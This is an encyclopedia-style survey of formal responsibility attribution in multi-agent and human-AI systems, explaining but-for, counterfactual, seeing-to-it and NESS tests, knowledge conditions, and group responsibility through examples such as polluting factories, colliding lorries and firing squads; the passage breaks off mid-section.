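# Formal responsibility attribution in multi-agent and human-AI systems

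## What it means to attribute responsibility formally

Formal responsibility attribution uses mathematical models, mostly from game theory and the theory of causation, to work out which of several agents is responsible for an outcome and to what degree. Philosophers and computer scientists developed it for cases in which many people, or people and machines, each contribute to a harm that none fully controls. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, formulated it in terms of game theory.

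On 6 March 1987 a ferry sank in the English Channel, killing nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found careless management and poor checking throughout the company, but the courts imposed no penalty that seemed to fit the disaster because they could not identify anyone, on board or ashore, who was seriously enough at fault. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) takes the case from the philosopher Philip Pettit. It is hard to say whether the crew, the managers, the company as a whole, or all of them in some proportion were responsible, partly because "responsible" has several meanings and the answer depends on which one is meant.

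### Senses of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several meanings of "responsible" with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for everyone's safety because his role gave him that duty. He drank every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, in the sense that he caused it. Doctors thought him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane. A court held him legally responsible for his negligence, and he is morally responsible for the deaths. The captain always said that the winter storms were responsible, which is also a causal claim. Since a storm has no duties and deserves no blame, causing a harm does not by itself imply either.

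Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adapt Hart's list to cases involving AI systems and keep four senses of responsibility: causal, role, legal and moral. On their account, an actor is causally responsible for an event if it was a cause of the event, even a minor one. They take causal responsibility to be necessary but not sufficient for legal liability and for moral responsibility. Liability also requires a legal duty, and blame requires that the actor fell short of a moral duty or a general standard of care.

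Responsibility does not always require causation. An employer can be liable for a wrong that an employee committed, as Porter and colleagues themselves note. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) adds the examples of a captain who answers for everything that happens on the ship and a parent who answers for a child. *What's my role?* (2024) treats causation as the general rule for moral responsibility and vicarious responsibility as an exception.

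Responsibility can also point backward, to something that has happened, as blame and liability do, or forward, to preventing something that may happen, as the duties of a role mostly do. Formal accounts use "forward" in a weaker sense. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) defines a group as forward responsible for an outcome if it has the power at the outset to rule that outcome out and no smaller part of the group has that power. This definition covers power but not duty, so it does not distinguish a lifeguard from a passer-by who is equally able to pull a child out of a canal.

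Most formal accounts cover only the part of moral responsibility that depends on who caused the outcome and who could have avoided it. Baier and colleagues call their account descriptive. They leave out values, virtues and intent, so they avoid the word "blameworthiness". Braham and van Hees go further and look for the conditions under which praise or blame would be justified, but they consider only outcomes that have already occurred and do not judge anyone's character. Neither account is a theory of legal liability.

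### What makes an agent responsible

Braham and van Hees adopt three conditions, which they describe as canonical. An agent is morally responsible for an outcome if and only if the agent chose autonomously, the agent's conduct was a causal factor in the outcome, and the agent had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. Baier and colleagues list nearly the same conditions: agency (the ability to plan and act intentionally), causal relevance, and the possibility of acting otherwise.

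Many philosophers also make knowledge a condition of responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives the example of Kurt, who takes John's lunch because he reasonably mistakes it for his own. Kurt caused the loss and could have left the lunch alone, but he does not seem blameworthy because he did not know the lunch was John's.

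Formal accounts differ in how they treat agents' knowledge. Braham and van Hees provisionally assume that agents know every available action and what each combination of actions leads to, and are uncertain only about what the others will do. Joseph Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) includes agents' beliefs in its measure of blame. It discusses a firing squad in which one marksman has the live bullet and nobody knows which. That marksman has degree of responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0. An agent's degree of blame, however, is their degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they consider possible. If there are ten marksmen and each thinks they are all equally likely to have the live bullet, each has degree of blame 1/10, which rises to 1 for a marksman who discovers that the bullet is his.

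The formal work relies mainly on the possibility of acting otherwise. The standard wording of this condition comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1969 paper *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, which argues against the principle of alternative possibilities, the claim that a person is "morally responsible for what he has done only if he could ...". In Frankfurt's counterexample, Black wants Jones to perform some act and will force him, by a threat, a potion or direct manipulation of his brain, if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides on the act for his own reasons and Black never intervenes, so Jones seems fully responsible although he could not have done otherwise.

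Philosophers still dispute the principle, but it is easy to express mathematically. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) follow a line of work in computer science in which "could have done otherwise" means having a strategy that avoids the harm no matter what the other agents do. They call the resulting concept counterfactual responsibility, and acknowledge in a footnote that Frankfurt found cases in which the principle fails. Under their definition, Jones is not responsible because Black can defeat any strategy he might adopt, which is the verdict Frankfurt thought wrong. In the version of their paper published in *Mind*, Braham and Van Hees use a condition they call avoidance potential, and report that their theory does allocate responsibility in Frankfurt's example.

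Cases like Jones's are common when many agents act at once, even though hidden manipulators are rare. A polluter whose neighbour would have poisoned the river anyway, for example, is in much the same position.

### The polluted river as a game and as a causal model

A standard example in this literature, which goes back to a 2016 book by Halpern, involves several factories on a river. Each holds a stock of a pollutant and either dumps it into the river or holds it back. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a version in which it takes 15 kg to kill the fish, and everybody knows this. The problem depends on how much each factory holds. Suppose first that two factories, A and B, hold 10 kg each, so the fish die only if both dump.

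If the factories choose once and independently, the situation is a strategic game, and a small table describes it completely.

| | B dumps | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A dumps** | fish die | fish live |
| **A holds back** | fish live | fish live |

Each cell corresponds to an action profile, which lists one action for each agent. With a third factory, C, and stocks of 20, 10 and 10 kg, there are eight profiles. The fish die in five of them: the four in which A dumps and the one in which only B and C dump.

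In an extensive-form game, the agents choose in turn along a tree, and each end point has an outcome. If A decides first and B sees the decision, the two-factory tree has one fork for A, two for B and four end points. A strategy specifies what an agent does at every point where it may have to act. A therefore has two strategies and B has four: always dump, never dump, do what A did, or do the opposite. If B cannot see A's choice, Baier and colleagues place B's two forks in a single information set, so B must choose the same way at both, and the tree then describes the same situation as the table. Visibility can matter a great deal. Suppose each factory has 20 kg, enough to kill the fish alone. If B has seen A hold back, it can be certain of saving the fish by holding back too, but it cannot be certain if it has to choose without seeing what A did.

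A coalition is any set of agents that the modeller treats as if they could act together. When each factory has 20 kg and the choices are simultaneous, neither A nor B alone can guarantee that the fish survive, but the coalition of A and B can, because both can hold back. A coalition need not be an organisation, and the two managers may never have met. Baier and colleagues also let the members of a coalition pool what they know. The model therefore gives a coalition the power its members would have if they coordinated, which may be more than they had in practice.

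A structural causal model describes the river with variables and equations. Let a = 1 if A dumps and a = 0 if it holds back, let b do the same for B, and let D = 1 if the fish die. With 10 kg at each factory, the equation for the fish is

D = 1 if 10a + 10b ≥ 15, and D = 0 otherwise.

Background conditions, such as the managers' orders, determine a and b. Suppose both factories dumped. To find what difference A made, we set a to 0, leave the other equations unchanged and recompute. This operation is called an intervention, and here it lowers D from 1 to 0. If B's manager imitates A, the equation for b is b = a, and the same intervention also changes b to 0.

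In a causal model, the other agents follow their equations, while in a game they can do anything the rules allow. Baier and colleagues show that one can rewrite a causal model as an extensive-form game with a player for each variable, and they argue that games express things that equations leave out. For instance, if Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, the usual equations do not record whether Billy knew that Suzy had already thrown.

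### From a model to a verdict

A full analysis has five steps: model the situation, test individuals, test groups, divide the group's responsibility into shares, and check whether anyone is left responsible. Baier and colleagues use a different order, starting with coalitions and deriving the individual shares from them.

Who can be held responsible depends a good deal on how the situation is modelled. Braham and van Hees illustrate this with a plant that dies because somebody promised to water it and did not. The Queen of England did not water it either, and if one failure to water is a cause of the plant's death, it is hard to see why the other is not. The only reason she bears no responsibility in the model is that the modeller did not include her as a player.

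Who is responsible also depends on which outcome counts as the harm. Mohsen and Naumov describe three factories and three lakes. Each factory must dump its load into one of two lakes, all choose at once, and two loads in the same lake kill its fish. Suppose two loads end up in Lake B. If the harm is the death of the fish in Lake B, each of the two factories that used it could have prevented the harm by using its other lake. But if the harm is defined as the death of fish in any lake, no factory could have been sure of preventing it, since the other two might have picked the same lake.

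In the river example, testing each factory individually sometimes singles out one as responsible. If A dumps 20 kg and B dumps 10 kg, only A could have guaranteed that the fish lived, so Jiang and Naumov hold only A responsible. If each dumps 10 kg, either could have guaranteed it, so both are responsible. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) calls this diffusion of responsibility and points out that each factory can then blame the other.

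Individual tests can also assign almost no blame when somebody is plainly at fault, so groups need their own test. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) describes fishermen who together wipe out a fish population. Each believed that the fish would almost certainly die out whatever he did, so each one's degree of blame is close to zero, though the group is clearly to blame. Once a group is found responsible, the usual way to divide its responsibility is the Shapley value, which averages what each member adds over every order in which the members could join.

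### Two senses of "responsibility gap"

Writers use "responsibility gap" for two different failures. In one, no single agent passes the test for responsibility. Jiang and Naumov define this gap as the set of action profiles that produce a forbidden outcome for which no agent is counterfactually responsible. Defined this way, the gap is a computable property of a decision procedure.

In the other, some agent passes but is not a fit bearer of responsibility. Andreas Matthias raised this worry about learning machines in 2004. Porter and colleagues assume that AI systems cannot be morally or legally responsible. They rule out moral responsibility because such systems cannot choose not to act as they do. Da Silva reports a definition by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich that closely fits this second failure: a merely minimal agent does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who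 had done the same would have been responsible.

Under Da Silva's wider definition, a gap exists wherever leading theories cannot assign as much responsibility as strong intuitions require. There can then be a gap even when several people are each partly responsible, as in the ferry disaster, but there is no gap after a storm if everyone did what they reasonably could to limit the damage. In the computable definition, such intuitions matter only when someone decides which outcomes to forbid.

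The two failures can occur separately. Suppose a software agent controls the valves at factory A, A holds 20 kg and B holds 10 kg, and both factories dump. The test identifies exactly one agent, the software at A, so there is no gap in the first sense. But if Porter and colleagues are right about machines, there is a gap in the second sense, at least until someone traces the decision back to the people who built the software or put it in charge of the valves.

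## Tests for whether a single agent is responsible

Philosophers and computer scientists use four main tests for individual responsibility. If factory A dumps 20 kg of pollutant, which is enough to kill the fish by itself, and factory B dumps 10 kg, which is not, only A passes all four. The tests give different results when several agents could each have caused the harm alone, or could have caused it only together.

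### The four tests

Under the but-for test, an agent is responsible for an outcome if the outcome occurred and a different choice by that agent would have prevented it, with everyone else's behaviour held fixed. In a strategic game, one checks this by changing only that agent's action in the action profile and looking up the result.

Counterfactual responsibility, the test that Jones fails in Frankfurt's example, requires the agent to have had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. Any agent who passes this test in a strategic game also passes the but-for test, because a strategy that works against everything the others might do also works against what they actually did.

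In its simplest form, seeing-to-it responsibility means that the action the agent actually chose made the outcome certain, whatever the others did. The idea comes from STIT logic (short for "seeing to it that"). Naumov and Tao (2021) point out in *Two Forms of Responsibility in Strategic Games* that, under this definition, a mother would count as seeing to it that 2 + 2 = 4, because this is true no matter what she does about her crying baby. They therefore add a condition from the logicians Horty and Belnap, which requires that the agent also had an alternative that would not have made the outcome certain.

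The NESS test identifies an agent's action as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set. Braham and van Hees use it as their condition for causation and translate it into game theory. A set of agents is sufficient if the actions they actually performed lead to the outcome whatever everyone else does. An agent is a causal factor if some sufficient set includes that agent and would not be sufficient without them. In Braham and van Hees's example, three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when two could have managed it. No single walker was needed and none could have lifted it alone, but any two of them form a sufficient set in which both are needed, so all three are causes of the rescue.

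In a strategic game, any agent who passes one of the other tests also passes the NESS test. If an agent passes the but-for test, the set of everyone's actions is sufficient for the outcome but stops being sufficient without that agent's action. If an agent saw to the outcome, that agent's own action is a sufficient set with one member. At least one agent always passes the NESS test unless the outcome was inevitable. Everyone's actions together are sufficient and the empty set is not, so removing the actions one at a time must at some point make the set insufficient. The agent whose removal does this passes the test.

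### Two cars and two lorries

*Responsible Mechanism Design* (Naumov, 2026) compares counterfactual and seeing-to-it responsibility in two traffic examples. Two self-driving cars, a and b, approach an intersection at the same speed, with car a further away. The cars choose simultaneously whether to slow down or keep their speed. Naumov ignores traffic rules because the question is who is responsible for a crash, not who broke the law.

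| Cars | b slows | b keeps speed |
|---|---|---|
| **a slows** | safe | safe |
| **a keeps speed** | collision | safe |

Suppose the cars collide. Car a could have prevented this by slowing down, and car b could have prevented it by keeping its speed, so both are counterfactually responsible. Neither saw to the collision, because whatever each car did, the other could still have avoided it.

Now replace the cars with lorries, which are longer, so that they miss each other only if a slows and b keeps its speed.

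| Lorries | b slows | b keeps speed |
|---|---|---|
| **a slows** | collision | safe |
| **a keeps speed** | collision | collision |

Neither lorry can guarantee safety, so neither is counterfactually responsible for any collision. But lorry a makes a collision certain by keeping its speed, and lorry b makes one certain by slowing down. Adding the but-for and NESS tests gives the following results.

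| What happened | But-for | Counterfactual | Seeing-to-it | NESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars: a keeps speed, b slows | a, b | a, b | nobody | a, b |
| Lorries: both slow | b | nobody | b | b |
| Lorries: both keep speed | a | nobody | a | a |
| Lorries: a keeps speed, b slows | nobody | nobody | a, b | a, b |

The last row illustrates the main objection to the but-for test. Each lorry made a choice that was bound to cause a crash, yet neither is responsible under the test because the other did the same. Defenders of the NESS test answer that an action counts if it was needed in some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome, even if the outcome would have happened without it.

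The counterfactual and seeing-to-it tests each identify some responsible agents that the other does not. Naumov therefore counts an agent as responsible if it passes either test, while allowing that different forms of responsibility may suit different contexts. Under this rule, every collision in the two examples has at least one responsible vehicle.

### Three factories on the river

The combined rule does less well on the river example. In the version with three factories, A, B and C hold 20, 10 and 10 kg and choose simultaneously. No factory can guarantee that the fish survive. If A holds back, B and C can still kill them by dumping 20 kg between them, and if B or C holds back, A can still kill them alone. Only A can guarantee that the fish die. The table covers the five profiles in which they die.

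| Who dumps | Total | But-for | Counterfactual | Seeing-to-it | NESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 kg | A | nobody | A | A |
| A and B | 30 kg | A | nobody | A | A |
| A and C | 30 kg | A | nobody | A | A |
| B and C | 20 kg | B, C | nobody | nobody | B, C |
| A, B and C | 40 kg | nobody | nobody | A | A, B, C |

The counterfactual column shows how demanding that test is. Even when A is the only polluter, it is not counterfactually responsible, because B and C might have killed the fish if A had held back. Seeing-to-it responsibility gives the more natural answer, since B and C did nothing and it seems odd to excuse A because of what they might have done. The stricter test can still be defended, because A had to choose without knowing what the others would do and so could not be sure of saving the fish.

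When only B and C dump, neither counterfactual nor seeing-to-it responsibility applies to anyone, so nobody is responsible under the combined rule. Yet either factory would have saved the fish by not dumping, so both meet the but-for test. When all three dump, however, no factory meets the but-for test, because the other two would still have dumped at least 20 kg without it.

The NESS test gives a plausible answer in both cases, but it makes B's status as a cause depend on whether C dumps, even though Factory B dumps the same 10 kg either way. If only A and B dump, B is not a cause of the fish dying, because its load is not necessary to any sufficient set. If C dumps as well, B and C together form a sufficient set, and B becomes a cause.

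These results assume simultaneous choices and can change when the factories take turns. For turn-based games, *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023) distinguishes a version of seeing-to-it based on the agent's strategy from one known as achievement seeing-to-it.

### From cause to responsibility

The NESS test covers only causation, and Braham and van Hees argue that an agent who causes an outcome need not be responsible for it. For example, Joan would like to attend a wedding with two friends. The first friend prefers a Bob Dylan concert, and the second will go to the cinema unless all three go to the wedding. Joan goes to the cinema too. Her choice was enough to ensure that the three would not be at the wedding together, so she passes both the NESS test and the seeing-to-it test. It still seems wrong to hold her responsible, because the first friend was never going to come.

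Braham and van Hees conclude that we should consider what the agent could reasonably expect the others to do. For each of the agent's strategies, they count the combinations of the others' choices under which the agent would not be a causal factor in the outcome. They include only combinations that could arise if everyone acted rationally. This count is the strategy's avoidance potential. An agent who was a causal factor is responsible, roughly, if another reasonable strategy had a higher avoidance potential.

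Suppose every combination of choices by A and C on the river is realistically possible. Holding back then has an avoidance potential of 4 for B, because B is never a cause if it does not dump. Dumping has an avoidance potential of 2, because B is a cause whenever C dumps too. So if all three factories dump, B cannot excuse itself by saying the fish would have died anyway.

Braham and van Hees use the same reasoning for two snipers who must decide at the same moment whether to shoot. The second will certainly shoot, and both do. The first sniper could not have saved the victim but could have avoided being a cause of the death, and on their account that is enough for responsibility. They explain responsibility in cases like Frankfurt's the same way. They acknowledge that anyone who thinks responsibility requires control over the outcome will find this hard to accept.

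It is less clear that avoidance potential alone excuses Joan. If she had gone to the wedding by herself, she would not have been a cause of the three friends' failure to attend together. That strategy therefore has a higher avoidance potential than going to the cinema, so excusing her requires some further reason.

Another objection concerns conditional strategies. Suppose one assassin poisons a victim in the morning. A second assassin, who planned to shoot the victim in the afternoon only if there was no poison, sees the poisoning and does nothing. If the second assassin's whole plan counts as a single choice, that choice guaranteed the victim's death, so the second assassin passes the NESS test without firing a shot. Braham and van Hees accept that this result is wrong. They propose applying the test to the actions the players actually took in the extensive-form game, but do not work this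 out. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* agrees with the spirit of their account but objects to its use of game theory in place of causal models.

### What the agent has to know

The counterfactual and seeing-to-it tests of responsibility can give absurd results when an agent has no way of knowing which action leads to which outcome. In 2017, two candidates who had tied for a seat on Northumberland County Council in England drew straws for it. In Naumov's version, one candidate holds a short straw and a long one with only the ends showing, and the other wins by pulling the long one. Suppose he pulls the short one, having had no way of knowing which was which. He is counterfactually responsible for his defeat because, once the straws were in place, pulling the long one would have won him the seat. He is also responsible under the seeing-to-it test because pulling the short one made his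 defeat certain.

The usual solution is to require a strategy that the agent knows will work. In *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information*, Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues (2019) hold a group, which can be a single agent, responsible only if it was able to rule out the bad outcome "given their knowledge". They define this using uniform strategies, in which an agent does the same thing in any two situations it cannot tell apart. The candidate cannot tell whether the long straw is on the left or the right, so a uniform strategy must choose the same side in both cases. He is not responsible because neither side is certain to win.

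Defining a known strategy is harder when a decision has several steps. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) begin with the simplest definition, which works backward from the end points at which the agent succeeds. An earlier point counts as one from which the agent knows how to succeed if there is one action that, from every point the agent cannot distinguish from it, leads either to success or to another point that counts.

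Naumov and Tao then construct an example in which the simple definition gives the wrong answer. An agent is at a point she recognises, and one of her actions would take her to a place she cannot distinguish from another. No single action works in both places, so the simple definition implies that she does not know how to succeed. But every action available at the place she would actually reach leads to a point that she recognises and from which she knows how to finish. Since she knows all this at the outset, she does have a way to succeed. She can go to the place she will not recognise, take any action there, and continue from the recognisable point she reaches. Naumov and Tao fix the definition by also counting any point from which every available action leads to a point that counts.

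The problem disappears if agents remember everything they have done, because they could then tell from memory where they were. Naumov and Tao keep the more general definition because some decision procedures require people to ignore things they know, as when a judge instructs a jury to disregard a witness's testimony.

*Two Forms of Responsibility in Strategic Games* sets a knowledge condition for both counterfactual and seeing-to-it responsibility. To be counterfactually responsible, an agent must know before acting which action would prevent the outcome. To be responsible for seeing to it, the agent must know at the moment of acting that the action will bring the outcome about. A lone executioner who shoots a prisoner is responsible in both ways. In a firing squad with only live rounds, no single member could have prevented the death, so none is counterfactually responsible. Each member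 is still responsible for seeing to the death, because each knows that firing will kill the prisoner.

A 1947 American procedure for military executions called for eight rifles, one to three of them loaded with blanks. Each member of the squad could tell from the recoil whether his rifle had held a live round, but only after firing. None knew when he fired that his shot would be lethal, so no member of the squad is responsible for the death under either definition.

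This seems too lenient. At least five of the eight rifles held live rounds, so everyone who fired knew that his was more likely than not to be loaded with one. Halpern's measure would give each of them some degree of blame. The American Model Penal Code, which Naumov and Tao cite, recognises liability for acting recklessly or negligently as well as knowingly. The straw-drawing case shows that ignorance can excuse an agent, but it does not show that any degree of uncertainty should.

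Uncertainty also complicates the condition that the agent had an alternative. Naumov and Tao consider requiring that the outcome was avoidable, that the agent knew it was avoidable, or only that the agent did not know it was unavoidable. They choose the last because it best captures the "guilty mind" of criminal law. Under this version, someone who shoots a terminally ill person, unaware that the person is about to die anyway, is responsible for seeing to the death.

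### Defining one kind of responsibility through another

Naumov and Tao also prove that counterfactual responsibility, which they call being blameable, is definable in terms of seeing-to-it once both include knowledge. Write ST(p) for "the agent sees to it that p". Their result is that

the agent is counterfactually responsible for p if and only if p is true and ST(not ST(not p)).

The formula holds when p happened and the agent saw to it that she did not see to its prevention. Suppose again that A holds 20 kg, B holds 10 kg, both dump, and A knows how much each holds. By dumping, A made certain that it was not guaranteeing the fish's survival, and it could have guaranteed their survival by holding back. The formula therefore holds for A, precisely because A had a known way of saving the fish.

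However, no formula built from counterfactual responsibility can define seeing-to-it, even if it also includes a term for what the agent knows before acting. The proof uses two games with a single player, Alice, who can choose action a, b or c. In both games, a always leads to a particular result, while c may or may not lead to it. The only difference is that b works like a in one game and like c in the other. If Alice chooses b and the result occurs, she saw to it only in the game where b works like a.

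Counterfactual responsibility cannot distinguish the two games. In both, Alice has no action that is certain to prevent the result, so she is not counterfactually responsible for it. Naumov and Tao show that when Alice chooses b and the result occurs, every more complicated statement about counterfactual responsibility and prior knowledge also has the same truth value in both games, so no such statement can mean that she saw to the result.

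The theorem concerns what a formal language can express. Software that reasons about responsibility could include only seeing-to-it and still express both concepts, but counterfactual responsibility and prior knowledge together would not be enough to do so. This does not make counterfactual responsibility a special case of seeing-to-it, since in the two-car example both cars are counterfactually responsible for the collision and neither sees to it. *Counterfactual and Seeing-to-it Responsibilities in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2023) gives the same result and a complete set of logical rules for seeing-to-it and prior knowledge.

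### Active and passive responsibility

The logician Emiliano Lorini and his collaborators distinguish active from passive responsibility. *Two Forms of Responsibility in Strategic Games* identifies active responsibility with seeing-to-it. Passive responsibility means allowing something to happen. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) defines it with the but-for test, which requires that the outcome occurred and that the agent could have prevented it by changing strategy while everyone else kept to theirs.

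Parker and colleagues point out that applying this definition requires full knowledge of everyone's strategies, which is demanding, particularly when some of the agents are people. A record of what people did is not enough, because a strategy also covers what they would have done in situations that never arose, such as whether a customer would have moved aside if the robot facing them had taken another route. Parker and colleagues do not solve this problem. They mainly want to help an agent anticipate its responsibility before it acts, and for that purpose the agent can consider every strategy the others might follow.

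Parker and colleagues' main addition is to allow several values at once. Suppose a cleaning robot in a shopping centre should water the plants and empty the bins, and does neither. If it had time for only one task, it could have prevented either failure, but not both. Holding it responsible for both failures together would make it just as responsible as a robot that had time for both tasks. Parker and colleagues therefore add a consistency requirement, under which an agent is responsible for a set of failures only if a single alternative strategy would have avoided all of them. The robot with less time can be responsible for either failure separately, but not for both together.

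They also allow for excuses. In another of their examples, the robot has two plans, and the result depends on what a customer does.

| | Customer does X | Customer does Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan 1** | plants and bins done | windows done |
| **Plan 2** | nothing done | plants and bins done |

Suppose the robot follows plan 1 and the customer does Y. The robot is passively responsible for the plants and the bins, since plan 2 would have taken care of both. Parker and colleagues define a stricter notion, liability. An agent is liable for a failure only if the alternative that would have prevented it was at least as good as the agent's own strategy no matter what the others did. The robot is not liable because it had a good reason to choose plan 1, which would have worked better than plan 2 if the customer had done X.

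This answers one complaint about the but-for test, that it judges a choice with hindsight. An agent can also use these definitions in advance. Parker and colleagues prove that an agent minimises its expected responsibility, with and without excuses, by choosing an undominated strategy that minimises regret. A strategy is undominated if no other strategy is at least as good in every case and better in some. Regret is how much better the agent could have done given what the others did.

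## When a group is responsible

Suppose again that factories A, B and C hold 20, 10 and 10 kg of pollutant, that 15 kg kills the fish, and that all three choose at once. No factory can guarantee by itself that the fish survive. A and B can together, because if both hold back, C can put only 10 kg into the river. A and C can too, but B and C cannot, because A's 20 kg is enough to kill the fish. Formal accounts therefore apply the test that each factory fails alone to coalitions. A coalition passes if it could have prevented the harm whatever everyone outside it did.

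### Minimal coalitions

All three factories together could also have saved the fish, because A and B are among them and adding members to a coalition never reduces its power. If power were enough for responsibility, the coalition of all agents would be responsible for any harm that some part of it could have prevented. *Group Responsibility for Exceeding Risk Threshold* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason for a minimality condition. A group is responsible for an outcome if the outcome occurred, the group could have prevented it, and no smaller group within it could have. In the river example, A and B form a minimal coalition, and so do A and C.

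There can be many minimal coalitions. Baier and colleagues discuss a secret ballot in which a candidate loses by 4 votes to 7. Before the vote, any six of the eleven voters could have guaranteed the candidate's victory, which makes 462 minimal coalitions. Given the votes as cast, any two of the seven opponents could have changed the result by switching, which makes 21.

The condition can also give odd results for organisations. If two directors could have stopped a fraud that the whole board planned, the two directors are responsible as a pair and the board is not. *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency* (2025) criticises earlier logics of group action as too extreme. In some, when a group brings something about, every larger group containing it does so too, while in others no larger group does. The paper finds that neither fits common sense and makes the answer depend on how cohesive the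 larger group is.

### Three definitions and a coin game

Baier and colleagues define three kinds of group responsibility and illustrate them with a three-player game. Player 1 first chooses mode A or mode B. In mode A, players 2 and 3 each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. In mode B, a coin is tossed, and player 3 sees how it lands before choosing heads or tails. In either mode, the outcome is bad if the two sides don't match.

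Forward responsibility belongs to any minimal coalition with a strategy that rules out the bad outcome from the start. Player 3 has no such strategy alone, because in mode A player 3 cannot see what player 2 chose. Players 1 and 3 have one, in which player 1 chooses mode B and player 3 copies the coin. Players 2 and 3 also have one, since they can agree on heads for mode A and player 3 can copy the coin in mode B. Players 1 and 2 have none, because player 3 can prevent a match in either mode.

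Strategic backward responsibility concerns a single play of the game that ended badly. A coalition is responsible in this sense if, at some point in that play, it had a strategy that it knew would prevent the bad outcome, and no smaller part of it ever had such a strategy during the play. If the players mismatch in mode A, the responsible coalitions are again players 1 and 3 together and players 2 and 3 together. If they mismatch in mode B, player 3 alone is responsible, because it saw the coin and failed to copy it.

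Causal backward responsibility also holds fixed what everyone outside the coalition would have done throughout the game and how chance turned out. A coalition is responsible if it could then have prevented the bad outcome by using a different strategy, again with no unnecessary members. This is the but-for test applied to groups. Suppose player 1 chooses mode A, player 2 chooses heads, player 3 chooses tails, and player 3 would have copied the coin in mode B. Player 1 alone could have prevented the mismatch by choosing mode B, and either player 2 or player 3 alone could have prevented it by choosing the other side.

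The table compares that play with one in mode B where the coin shows heads and player 3 chooses tails. In the second play, players 2 and 3 would both have chosen heads in mode A, so player 1 could have prevented the mismatch by choosing mode A.

| Play | Forward | Strategic backward | Causal backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mismatch in mode A** | 1 and 3 together; 2 and 3 together | 1 and 3 together; 2 and 3 together | 1 alone; 2 alone; 3 alone |
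| **Mismatch in mode B** | 1 and 3 together; 2 and 3 together | 3 alone | 1 alone; 3 alone |

Applying the but-for test to groups repairs the main defect of the individual test. When one lorry kept its speed and the other slowed down, each choice alone made a crash certain, so neither lorry passed the test individually. The two lorries pass it as a group because they would have been safe if both had chosen differently.

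The causal definition can also identify incitement. In another of Baier and colleagues' examples, guard 1 loads a gun, guard 2 could fire it but does not, and guard 3 shoots the prisoner. If guard 3 would have shot regardless, only guard 3 is causally responsible. If guard 3 shot to finish what the others had begun, and would not have shot if guard 1 had left the gun unloaded, guard 1 is also causally responsible.

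Under the strategic definition, belonging to a responsible coalition is not by itself evidence that an agent did anything wrong. Suppose, in the river example, that B and C dump their 10 kg each and A holds back. The strategically responsible coalitions are still A with B and A with C, since only those pairs could have been sure of saving the fish. A belongs to both, although it is the only factory that did not pollute. The causal definition gives the more natural answer that B and C are each responsible.

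### Pooled information

Baier and colleagues test a coalition by turning the game into a two-player game between the coalition and everyone else. The coalition can base each decision on whatever its members have seen and done so far. Without this rule, a coalition of players 2 and 3 would not know which side player 2 had just chosen in mode A, even though the coalition made that choice. Those two could still guarantee a match by agreeing on a side beforehand, but in other games a coalition can prevent the harm only if a member who acts later knows what an earlier one saw.

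The rule pools what the members of a group know. Suppose a guard who has seen the code that stops a pump acts first, and a colleague who has not seen it must then type it in. The two guards count as able to stop the pump even if they never spoke. Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, consider such pooled knowledge too weak a basis for blame. They require every member to know that the joint plan would work, so the two guards would not be responsible. They reject the stricter condition of common knowledge, which also requires everyone to know that everyone knows, and so on without end, because it would hardly ever hold.

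With pooling, Baier and colleagues can prove a theorem that connects forward and backward responsibility in games with perfect recall, where no player forgets what they have seen or done. In such a game, a coalition is forward responsible if and only if, for every play that ends badly, it contains a coalition that is strategically backward responsible for that play, and no smaller part of it meets this condition.

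If a coalition could have prevented the bad outcome from the start, then every play that ended badly has a point at which the coalition could have prevented it, namely the start. For the converse, suppose every bad play has such a point, and take the earliest one on each. Because the coalition remembers everything its members saw and did, no play can pass through two of these earliest points. The strategies for preventing the outcome from each point therefore never conflict, and together they form one strategy that works from the start.

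In the coin game, players 1 and 3 together meet the condition because they are jointly responsible for a mismatch in mode A, and player 3 is responsible for a mismatch in mode B. Player 3 alone does not meet it because player 3 is not responsible alone in mode A. The theorem links a general claim about who has power over an outcome to verdicts about particular events.

### How hard the check is

Baier and colleagues also prove that checking whether a given coalition is responsible takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size. For forward responsibility, the coalition receives a payoff of 1 if it avoids the bad outcome and −1 if it does not, and everyone else receives the opposite. Standard methods for such games find the highest average payoff the coalition can guarantee. If that is 1, the coalition can prevent the bad outcome for certain.

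Checking that the coalition is minimal requires repeating the calculation with each member removed in turn, so a coalition of five needs six runs, one for the whole coalition and one without each member. Strategic backward responsibility requires a similar calculation starting from each point on the play. For causal backward responsibility, one first deletes the branches that the other agents' strategies, or chance, ruled out.

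The theorem shows only that checking one coalition is manageable relative to the size of a tree that is already written down, and that tree can be very large. If thirty factories each choose once between dumping and holding back, the tree has more than a billion end points, and there are as many coalitions to consider.

### Two stone-throwers and two assassins

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl would give a different answer when two agents each do enough to cause harm. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones accurately at a bottle, but Suzy's stone arrives first and breaks it.

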